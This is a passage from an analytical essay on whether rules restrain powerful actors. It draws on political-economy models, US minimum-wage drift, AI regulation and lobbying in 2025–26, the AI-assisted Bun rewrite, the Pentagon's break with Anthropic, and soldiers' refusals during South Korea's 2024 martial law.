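One of his examples is the effect of democracy on economic growth. Suppose there are 100 democracies and 100 dictatorships, and half of each have an economic crisis. Every economy grows by 4 per cent without a crisis and shrinks by 2 per cent with one, whatever its form of government. Now suppose the 50 democracies in crisis become dictatorships, and the crises continue the next year. The remaining democracies all grow by 4 per cent. There are now 150 dictatorships, of which 50 grow by 4 per cent and 100 shrink by 2 per cent,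 so their average growth is zero. Democracy therefore appears to raise growth by 4 percentage points, even though it has no effect on growth in this example.

Presidents who still face term limits may be the ones who were too weak to remove them. A study could therefore find that presidents with term limits leave office more often than presidents without them, even if the limits had no effect. To know a limit's effect, we would need to know what the same president would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

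Przeworski's argument shows that an apparent restraint could be an illusion, but not that it usually is. In a later work, *Institutions, development, and causality* (2025), Przeworski allows that the causal relation between institutions and development may differ between contexts.

### How an elite can offset a change in the rules

Acemoglu and Robinson use a 2008 model to explain how an elite can lose legal power and still get the policies it wants. In each period, a small elite and a much larger group of citizens compete for control. The winner decides how the labour market works now and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.

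Suppose 10 landowners employ 100 workers, each of whom produces 10. In a competitive labour market the workers keep everything they produce. If the landowners hold wages down by force, total output falls by a fifth to 800, and the landowners take half of it. Each landowner gains 40, while each worker's income falls from 10 to 4. The workers lose 600 altogether and the landowners gain only 400, but each landowner has almost seven times as much at stake as each worker.

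Members of either group can spend money to gain de facto power, for example on bribes, lobbying or armed gangs. The landowners' power equals their total spending. The workers' power varies randomly because they only sometimes manage to organise, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. Let x be the landowners' spending minus the workers' advantage from democracy. Suppose the random part of the workers' power averages 10, and the landowners win with probability 1 − e^(−x/10) when x is above zero.

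| x | Landowners' chance of winning | What one landowner gains on average from spending 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 39% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 63% | 1.5 |
| 13.9 | 75% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.5 |

The landowners keep spending until another unit brings in no more than it costs, which happens when x is 13.9. A worker has only 6 at stake, so a unit of spending never brings him more than 0.6, and he spends nothing.

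Under a dictatorship, the landowners spend a total of 13.9 and have a 75 per cent chance of winning. Democracy then gives the workers an advantage of 5. If the landowners kept their spending the same, their chance would fall to 59 per cent. But another unit of spending would now bring a landowner about 1.6, so the landowners raise their total to 18.9 and their chance returns to 75 per cent. Each landowner pays 0.5 more, and the workers are no more likely to get competitive wages than before they could vote. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

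Because the winner also chooses the next political system, landowners who defeat democracy avoid this extra spending later. A somewhat stronger democracy gives them more to save, so they fight harder and win slightly more often. A much stronger one can make them give up. If democracy gave the workers an advantage of 20, a landowner who expected no help from the others would have to spend 33.9 alone for a 75 per cent chance of gaining 40. That chance is worth only 30, so he would spend nothing. If he expected the other nine to pay their shares, he would need to spend only about 3.4, so he would contribute. Whether democracy is secure can therefore depend on whether members of the elite expect one another to contribute.

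The exact offset depends on special assumptions, including that money buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If democracy halved the effect of each unit of spending, the landowners' chance of winning would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. Halving their gain from low wages would lower it by the same amount. If both happened, they would stop spending and never win. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise conclude that political reform is more effective when it comes with economic reform.

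In an extension of the model, overthrowing a democracy takes more power than influencing its economic policy. Democracy may then last a long time while the elite gets the policies it wants. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. The elite may even get those policies more often than under a dictatorship, because it is also spending to bring democracy down. This result depends on the model's assumption about how the citizens' strength varies.

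The model gives less support than it first seems to for the view that rules only reflect power. Even in the case of invariance, the elite must use more resources to get the same result under democracy. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) treats political institutions and the distribution of resources as separate things that change slowly and affect each other. A group that benefits from both can use its power to preserve the institutions and gain a larger share of resources.

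### Southern landowners after the Civil War

Southern landowners lost their slaves in the Civil War but kept their land and regained cheap labour. The historian Jonathan Wiener followed rich planter families in part of Alabama, and the war barely changed how many of them kept their place in the local elite. About 43 per cent did so through the 1860s, compared with 47 per cent in the 1850s.

*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compared white Southern households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more wealth by 1870. Bunk's *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable* puts the losses at 38 per cent at the median and 75 per cent among the richest. Yet the slaveholders' sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and the grandsons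 had fully caught up by 1940.

Ager and colleagues think marriage and connections to other elite families may have helped with the recovery. They find less evidence that fathers passed on business ability or skills. This fits the idea that an elite's power lies partly in its organisation, which emancipation left intact. But the study measures wealth, and a family could have recovered by marrying well even if it had no influence over wages or voting laws. The study also compares white families with one another, so it cannot show how much of the recovery came at the expense of Black workers.

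The Southern system eventually broke down. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to Black migration to the North, machines that picked cotton, the civil rights movement and federal intervention. In their model, migration and machines reduced what landowners gained from controlling labour, and the civil rights movement made landowners' intimidation less effective.

Institutionalists can point out that new rules were part of this change. Mississippi had registered about 7 per cent of its eligible Black voters before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which suspended literacy tests there and let federal officials register voters. Two years later the figure was about 60 per cent. The Act passed because the national balance of power had changed, but few Black voters in Mississippi were registered until Congress gave federal officials the authority to register them.

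### When rules have held against powerful people

In 2009 the Colombian Congress approved a referendum that could have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third consecutive term. He was popular and would probably have won. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court rejected the referendum by seven votes to two. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

President Harry Truman also gave way to a court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in June, and he returned the mills at once. The steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks. Truman complied even though he commanded the armed forces, the court had no force of its own, and he believed the war effort needed the steel.

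Przeworski could reply that both presidents were weaker than they looked. Truman was unpopular by 1952, and defying the court might have led Congress to impeach him. Uribe's former defence minister won the next election, so Uribe's side lost little at the time by obeying the court. But if we decide how powerful a president was only after seeing whether he obeyed, the power account will fit every case, so we can't use it to predict whether a president will obey.

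Private owners have also lost to rules. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, whose main owner, John D. Rockefeller, was the richest man in America. The company split into 34 parts despite his opposition, but he kept his shares in the new companies, and their price rose so much that he became even richer. The law restrained how he could organise his business, but he could still use his wealth to buy influence under later rules.

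If rules only reflect power, it is also hard to see why powerful people put so much effort into changing them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, landowners prefer dictatorship because democracy costs them money. People who design rules make mistakes too, so the rules don't always serve their interests. Viktor Orbán's party wrote an electoral law that later gave its opponents a two-thirds majority, which they used against the party.

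### How a rule can change without repeal

Powerful people may not need to attack a rule if its effects change in their favour. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described several kinds of gradual change in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). In displacement, people replace an old rule with a new one. In layering, they add new rules beside the old, as Congress did when it encouraged private retirement accounts without closing Social Security. In conversion, they put an existing rule to a new purpose, as American courts did when they used the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business monopolies, against striking workers.

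Drift, by contrast, requires no new rule or purpose. The political scientist Jacob Hacker, who developed the idea in work on American social policy, stressed that it can be deliberate. Politicians who know that a rule is losing its effect and block attempts to update it have made a choice, even though they have passed no law. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen describe drift and conversion as hidden faces of institutional change in a chapter of *Advances in Comparative-Historical Analysis*, edited by Mahoney and Thelen.

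In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen proposed that the kind of institutional change depends on how easily defenders of the existing rule can block a new one, and how much room the existing rule leaves for interpretation or lax enforcement.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
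| Defenders cannot easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

The table helps predict how someone will try to get around a rule. For example, an owner who cannot repeal a precise safety law may ask for a voluntary scheme beside it. If he has friends in the agency that enforces a vague law, he may get the agency to interpret it his way. But the table does not fit the minimum wage, the usual example of drift, because a wage fixed in dollars leaves almost no room for interpretation. Hacker's version fits this case better, because he expects drift where people can neither formally revise a rule nor put it to a new use.

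### The federal minimum wage

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. By September 2025, consumer prices had risen by about 51 per cent, so $7.25 bought only as much as $4.81 had in 2009. The minimum would have had to rise to about $10.93 to keep its value. Someone who works 40 hours a week all year at $7.25 earns $15,080, about $7,700 less than at that higher rate. At 3 per cent inflation, the minimum would lose roughly another 14 cents, in 2009 dollars, over the next year.

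Employers got this cut of a third without breaking the law or asking anyone to change it. If they had asked Congress in 2009 to lower the minimum to $4.81, they would have faced a public fight and almost certainly lost. Their allies only had to prevent an increase. The House of Representatives voted in 2019 to raise the minimum to $15 in stages, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

Veto points only partly explain why the federal minimum wage did not rise. In 2021, 58 of the 100 senators voted against adding a $15 minimum to a spending bill, so the proposal lacked even a simple majority. Some senators thought $15 would lead to job losses in poorer states. About 30 states have also set higher minimums, so the federal minimum now matters mainly in the others.

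A legislature can prevent this kind of drift by tying the amount to an index, as Congress did for Social Security pensions in the 1970s. Pensions now rise with prices unless Congress intervenes, so inertia protects pensioners, whereas it works against low-paid workers.

### What unchanged law gives an owner of AI

Many taxes and legal duties depend on a company having employees. Suppose a US company employs 1,000 people at $80,000 each. The company and its staff together owe 15.3 per cent of those wages, or about $12.2 million a year, in payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare. If the owner replaces all the staff with AI, these payments fall to zero even though the tax law has not changed. The owner may pay more tax on profits, but that tax does not automatically go to the same programmes. Rules on working hours and unfair dismissal would still be in force, but they would not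 constrain the company because it would have no employees.

Veto points help an owner in this position. Suppose a bill to tax or regulate his AI has to pass five stages, with an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each. Its chance of becoming law is 33 per cent. If he can halve its chance at one stage, its overall chance falls to 16 per cent.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that those who control advanced AI will have good reason to spend money on political influence. In the model, an elite spends more when it has fewer members and more to gain, and a handful of AI companies fits both conditions. The cost of new AI rules falls on a few owners, while the benefits might be spread over millions of people who each have little reason to campaign for them.

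Old laws can also restrain an AI owner when courts apply them to new conduct. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had copied books from pirate libraries. The claim was based on copyright law that Congress had written long before such AI existed. Broad laws on negligence, fraud or monopoly might apply in the same way. Inertia protects an owner less where a judge can stretch existing rules to cover the owner's conduct than where those rules are narrow and tied to human workers.

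### AI laws in 2025 and 2026

Legislative deadlock does not always benefit owners. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Several AI companies and investors wanted federal law to override the states' rules. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to a defence bill later that year and failed again.

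In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states could keep theirs unless a court or Congress overrode them. The companies needed Congress to act, so the veto points that could have protected them from a federal law protected the state laws instead.

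AI companies and investors have also put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group opposed what it considered a patchwork of restrictive state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups.

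This looks much like the investment in de facto power that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, but the industry was divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Money on both sides makes the results harder to interpret, because some AI owners could help pass a law that others oppose.

California and New York both passed AI laws despite opposition, but each law was weaker than the one first proposed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after heavy lobbying, then in September 2025 signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, that December, after negotiations that cut its maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act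 For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026). These outcomes resemble the partial offset in Acemoglu and Robinson's model more than the complete one.

In the European Union, inertia favoured regulation. The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, would apply from 2 August 2026 unless legislators changed the date. Companies and several governments asked for a delay. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The change postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

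The EU's delay is better evidence for the power account than anything that happened in Congress, because supporters of the delay had to get a new law through several institutions and succeeded. But the evidence is still ambiguous. Officials who fully supported the duties might also have delayed them if companies had no agreed way to comply, and the legislators who granted the delay also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from December 2026.

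### Telling restraint from reflection

A fair test of whether institutions restrain the powerful would compare people who are equally powerful but live under different rules. Votes that narrowly miss a threshold come close to this. Orbán's 2016 amendment on migrants failed by two votes. Two more votes would have passed it but would hardly have made him more powerful in the country. A large collection of such near misses would show the effect of thresholds by themselves, at least while governments respect the result.

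Random assignment provides even better evidence. Since the 1990s India has reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, and in some states officials chose the villages at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004) that in West Bengal, councils with reserved posts invested more in drinking water, which women there had asked for more often than men. Men had as much wealth and influence in these villages as in the others, so the difference came from the rule. This disproves the strongest claim, that rules never have an effect of their own. But no village leader could overturn the rule, so the study doesn't show what happens when a rule threatens someone who could.

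Researchers can't randomly assign term limits to presidents, but they can measure a president's power before a dispute begins, using her support in the legislature, the army and the polls, and then predict whether she will obey. If those measures predict the outcome equally well whatever the law requires, the law adds nothing to the explanation. If equally strong presidents obey more often where a clear rule exists, power alone doesn't explain their behavior. Przeworski would still worry about hidden differences between the countries. He recommends trying different assumptions about those differences and trusting a result only if it holds up under them.

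Advanced AI may provide another test, because it could change who has power while the laws stay the same. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, acknowledges that institutions have a lot of inertia but predicts that incentives will prevail in the long run, without specifying how long that would take. One of its historical examples is the spread of iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, but iron could arm a large part of the population, so power spread more widely.

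We could test the prediction by following particular owners as they come to depend on fewer people. Suppose an AI company replaces most of its staff over five years while its legal duties stay the same. If it still files accurate safety reports, pays fines and obeys court orders that cost it money, the rules are still restraining it, or at least the officials who enforce them are. If it stops and nobody makes it resume, its earlier compliance probably depended on employees or others it no longer needs. Its lobbying would need separate study, because a company that obeys every law may have already kept the costly ones from passing.

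## Whether advanced AI lowers the cost of leaving an institution

A ruler who keeps an institution because replacing it would take too much work might change her mind if AI could do most of that work. Each of Arthur's four sources of increasing returns corresponds to a burden of leaving. Someone has to build the replacement, people have to learn to run it, everyone who dealt with the old institution has to switch to the new one, and they have to believe it will last. AI may reduce some of these burdens far more than others, and different people bear them.

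Suppose a government wants a new land registry. The figures below are made up, in millions.

| Cost | Who bears it | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software and converting records | Government | 40 | 5 |
| Training clerks | Government | 30 | 5 |
| Changing how banks, lawyers and landowners work | Users | 100 | 60 |

The total falls by 59 per cent, from 170 to 70, but the government's share falls by 86 per cent, from 70 to 10. Users save less because, although AI could fill in the new forms for them, a bank would still have to check that a title in the new register was good security for a loan. The table leaves out expectations because nobody pays for them directly. If buyers think the next government will bring back the old register, they may avoid the new one even if it is cheap to use.

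A government that had to compensate the users would pay 70 with AI instead of 170 without it. If it could order them to change without compensation, it would pay 10 with AI instead of 70 without it. AI therefore reduces the government's cost by a larger proportion when the government can leave other people to bear their own costs.

### Moving Bun to another language

Programmers have already used AI to make replacing a large body of code much easier. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this between 3 and 14 May with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

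Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. He tried the method on three files and then on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two more checked it for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and another corrected them. Up to 64 copies worked at once. Early on they undid one another's work, so Sumner had to change their instructions. Once the program ran, the copies fixed the code that failed Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

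The AI took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year and could not have improved Bun in any other way during that time, so without AI he would never have attempted to change languages. He writes that until very recently the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like his. AI ended a lock-in of the kind Arthur described.

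Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the three engineer-years are his own estimate. Willison (2026) found the new version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This confirms that Anthropic trusted the result enough to ship it, but not how much work the translation would have taken without AI. The translation also broke 19 things, all of which the team has fixed. On 8 July, almost eight weeks after Sumner adopted the new code, ordinary users could still get it only as a preview, so preparing the release took longer than the translation.

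Bun's users had almost nothing to learn, because the Rust version was meant to behave exactly like the Zig one. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change in Claude Code. The port shows how far AI can reduce the cost of building a replacement, but it is little evidence of whether people would move to something that worked differently.

### Why a court is harder to replace than a program

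Sumner could check the new code because the tests already specified what Bun should do, and they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. He could run them as often as he liked without harming anyone. If the new version had failed, the old one would still have been there. He also had the authority to replace the old version.

Nobody has a comparable set of tests for a court. A government could give an AI judge 10,000 old cases and compare its rulings with the human ones, but human judges will have got some of those cases wrong, and new cases raise questions that old ones didn't. Even perfect agreement wouldn't make the AI's rulings binding. In a dispute over a house, for example, the loser has to comply or officials have to force them to, and a bank has to accept the winner as the owner.

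A pension system is partly like Bun, because the government can calculate every payment with both the old and the new software and compare the results. If the system pays 50 million people and the new software gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, the comparison would reveal those 5,000 errors before anyone lost money. But new software would not reduce what the government owes to people who have already paid in.

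Offices also depend on unwritten knowledge. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, recalls Friedrich Hayek's argument that the main difficulty of central planning was gathering local knowledge, not processing data. Soviet planners could manage standard operations but struggled when technology became uncertain. An AI system that had read every tax rule might still not know which rules inspectors sensibly ignore. The inspectors could explain, but they may prefer not to if they expect to lose their jobs as a result. Staying silent would protect them only for a while, since the AI could also learn from their files and messages, or by working beside them for a year.

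### Adoption at the speed of people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities grow fast, as they argued in a 2025 essay and again in a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work. Each step takes time, and changes in the law may take longer.

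Narayanan compares AI with electricity in slides for the World Bank. Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before they gained much from them, because the large gains came from redesigning the whole factory. He also notes that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 per cent more productive. These figures date from 2024, before most of the tools that can carry out long tasks by themselves were available.

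The share of firms that report using AI in the US Census Bureau's regular surveys has risen since then. But a firm can use AI every day and still depend on all its staff, so this share is weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over.

Studies of programmers show more directly that AI increases the writing of code more than the release of software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Using every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, raised the number of saved code changes by 180 per cent, but projects rose by only 50 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new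 apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on checking and releasing it. If the two count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

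output = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

When A and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to only 1.21, and unlimited code raises it to 1.26. To raise output further, someone has to increase H or let AI do that work as well.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers over 28 months at a software firm where managers have begun to do the latter. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. The average developer went from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3, but the firm took ten months to reach the target. The announcement itself had little effect. Each developer's output rose when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. After allowing for factors that affected the whole firm, the estimated gain was 46 per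 cent. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the firm had willing staff and unlimited AI tools and still could not speed up the learning. But human review limited the firm's output only as long as its managers insisted on it. Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code, and the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, though this measure misses many kinds of defect.

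Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured by the many steps between an AI capability and its effects. They argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, so individuals and institutions have many chances to intervene. They are thinking of adoption across most of society. But a head of government needs only a few ministries to adopt AI, and if she directs both the ministries and the AI, far fewer people have a say in its deployment. Their argument is more convincing about people outside her control. In a European Commission survey that Nagar and Eaves cite, firms named legal problems such as liability among the main obstacles to adopting AI. For example, an insurer can delay the use of an AI surgeon by refusing to cover it, without needing anyone's permission.

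### Reforming an institution or building another beside it

A ruler unhappy with the courts can reform them or create new ones to do the same job alongside them. Reformed courts keep their users, records and legal authority, but the ruler has to work with the existing judges and may need the legislature's consent. Creating new courts lets the ruler avoid those judges, but the new courts start without users and need other institutions to recognise their decisions.

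AI may favour building new institutions over reforming old ones. In the firm that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022. The estimate for older collections was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish statistically from no effect. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. AI might likewise help less in government offices full of old forms and exceptions. A parallel institution is also cheaper to run if AI does its clerical work. This weakens a restraint implied by Page's argument, that a ruler often lacks the money to run two institutions at once.

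Hitler's government took this route with the courts. In December 1933 Germany's supreme court acquitted four of the five men accused of burning the parliament building. The government left that court in place, and in April 1934 it set up a People's Court to try treason cases, with judges it chose itself. It didn't have to persuade anyone to use the new court, because the police brought the defendants there.

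Irish republicans had no such power when they set up their own courts during the war of independence (1919 to 1921). The British courts remained open, but in much of the country people took their disputes to the republican ones. The IRA enforced some of the decisions, but landowners and tenants would have brought few cases if they had not expected their neighbours to respect the rulings.

AI could have supplied either court with clerks and perhaps judges, but only the Irish courts needed the public to change its habits. A private owner of AI is in a position closer to that of the Irish courts. He can settle disputes between his customers, and if he holds their payments he can enforce the result, but he cannot make a land registry accept his ruling. New institutions also tend to need other institutions alongside them. Nagar and Eaves point out that British fire insurers helped corporations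 expand during the Industrial Revolution. An owner who created a private currency would likewise need shops and lenders to accept it.

### Leaving an AI supplier

A government that replaces officials with AI may become dependent on the company that supplies it. The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows that leaving such a supplier can take months. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but he also allowed a six-month phase-out.

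News organisations disagreed about who had been given the six months. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* mentions only the Pentagon. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) describes a phase-out for agencies using the products at various levels. The GSA, which handles federal purchasing, removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule the same day, and its statement mentions no grace period. The military's terms are clearer from an order of 6 March, published in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave commanders 180 days, which ended on 2 September, and would consider exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative.

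Some agencies could switch AI providers quickly. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. Its staff could keep using the same chatbot.

The military had built Claude into its work much more deeply. Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform run by Palantir, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor's estimate that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch, or prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end.

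The reversal that some expected was partial. In March a federal court in California paused Trump's wider order, and the GSA restored Anthropic's products. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's own exclusion of the company, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports.

The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Trump's order. Reports conflict about the last stage of the move. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had moved months before. A BBC report, reposted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites people who said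 that the military was still using Claude in the week before the announcement and that Claude was embedded in Maven.

Seven months is a long time for an organisation that can order its staff to obey, though much less than the contractor estimated. The technical work caused some of the delay, but so did the United States' war with Iran and the unresolved court case. The figure is therefore better read as the time one large organisation took under pressure than as the minimum needed to change suppliers.

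Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI, because OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed contracts with it. A supplier can restrain a ruler only if its rivals also refuse, or if she can't wait for a replacement. Michael now thinks it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily leave any one of them, and each has less power to insist on limits. A private owner who develops his own AI has no AI supplier who could refuse him, though he may still need others to supply chips and electricity.

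### Costs that depend on other people's habits

AI does least to reduce the costs that depend on what people outside an institution know, do and expect. It could teach a lawyer a new registry's procedures or convert documents between the old and new systems. If the conversion is good enough, people need not all move at the same time, so even coordinating the move may become easier. But AI cannot guarantee that a future government will honour what the new registry records.

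A head of government can shift many of these costs to the users. If she closes the old registry and recognises no sale recorded elsewhere, landowners have to learn the new system at their own expense. As with a closed pension scheme, these costs restrain her only if she shares the landowners' losses. A private owner usually has to offer people lower prices or a better service to get them to switch, unless he owns something they can't do without.

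Coercion works less well on expectations. Suppose a house is worth 200,000, and a bank sees a 5 per cent chance that the next government will reject the title recorded in the new register and leave the bank with nothing. If the bank lends the full value, its expected loss is 10,000. The ruler can order the bank to use the register, but the bank will want to charge more interest or lend less. She could force it to lend on the old terms or replace it with a state bank, and then the state would bear the risk. If she didn't need a working mortgage market, she could ignore the problem.

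Researchers would have to time each stage of a replacement separately to find out whether AI is making institutions easier to leave. Suppose that without AI a new benefits system takes 300 days to build and 600 more to move everyone onto it. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days and changes nothing else, the total falls from 900 days to 630, or by 30 per cent. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the 600 days also shrank sharply, that would count against their view, at least for systems of that kind. A government that introduced AI in randomly chosen offices first could measure its effect on both stages, along with the hours that people outside those offices lost.

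Researchers would need to measure the power to coerce separately. They could compare replacements where leaders forced users to move with similar ones where users had a choice, and record how tax revenue, borrowing costs and support for the leaders changed afterwards. If forced changes were quick and the leaders lost nothing, users' switching costs would be real but would not restrain the leaders. Dependence on suppliers is simpler to test. An agency could turn off its main AI model for a day, switch to another, and count the tasks that stopped.

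## Whether AI can replace the people who carry out orders

If a ruler wanted to replace a court, AI could convert the old court's records for the new one, but someone would still have to keep the old judges out of the building. Rulers have always needed people for this kind of work, and people sometimes refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president sent soldiers and police to stop the legislature from voting, but enough of them delayed or held back that the vote went ahead.

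### South Korea's six hours of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol's opponents controlled the National Assembly, and they were cutting his budget and had brought 22 impeachment motions against his officials. At 22:27 on 3 December he declared martial law on television, and a decree soon banned the Assembly and political parties from operating. South Korea's constitution allows martial law in war or a similar emergency. It also requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so Yoon's opponents needed 151 votes.

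Yoon tried to keep them from voting. About 1,900 police blocked the entrances, according to the constitutional law blog ICONnect, and some members climbed over the walls. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told army commanders to "break down the door and pull out those inside". Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building, according to the court's ruling, translated in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

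According to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), the helicopters needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul. He refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, and they arrived at 23:40. At 01:02, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law.

By then the soldiers had been at the Assembly for 82 minutes and had removed none of the 190 members. They would have had to remove 40 to bring the vote below 151.

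Won describes refusals elsewhere that night. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, did not act when Yoon phoned and told him to help with arrests. All seven members of one military command's legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. But other troops did enter the commission, take duty officers' phones and photograph the computer system. The defence ministry later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

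Some accounts come from people with a strong reason to make themselves look good. Lee Jin-woo led the Capital Defence Command, which sent 200 troops. The Korea Times (2024) reported his claim that his subordinates had told him they could not carry out the order, and that none of his men entered the main building. A year later he withdrew his testimony that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out (Lokmat Times, 2025).

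The best-known refusal is also in dispute. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who served under Lee, received a medal for telling troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. One special prosecutor judged that he had been passive or had refused his orders, but The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that another charged him in August 2026 with taking part in the insurrection. OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문* reports that prosecutors allege he had already sent other soldiers over the Assembly's walls, and suspect he changed his mind only after the vote. He denies the charges. If the prosecutors are right, his refusal did not make the vote possible and may have been a response to it.

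### What the vote did and what reluctant people did

Scholars disagree about what stopped Yoon. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that only the military's self-restraint did. GIGA, a German research institute, credits pushback from institutions. The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's prompt vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

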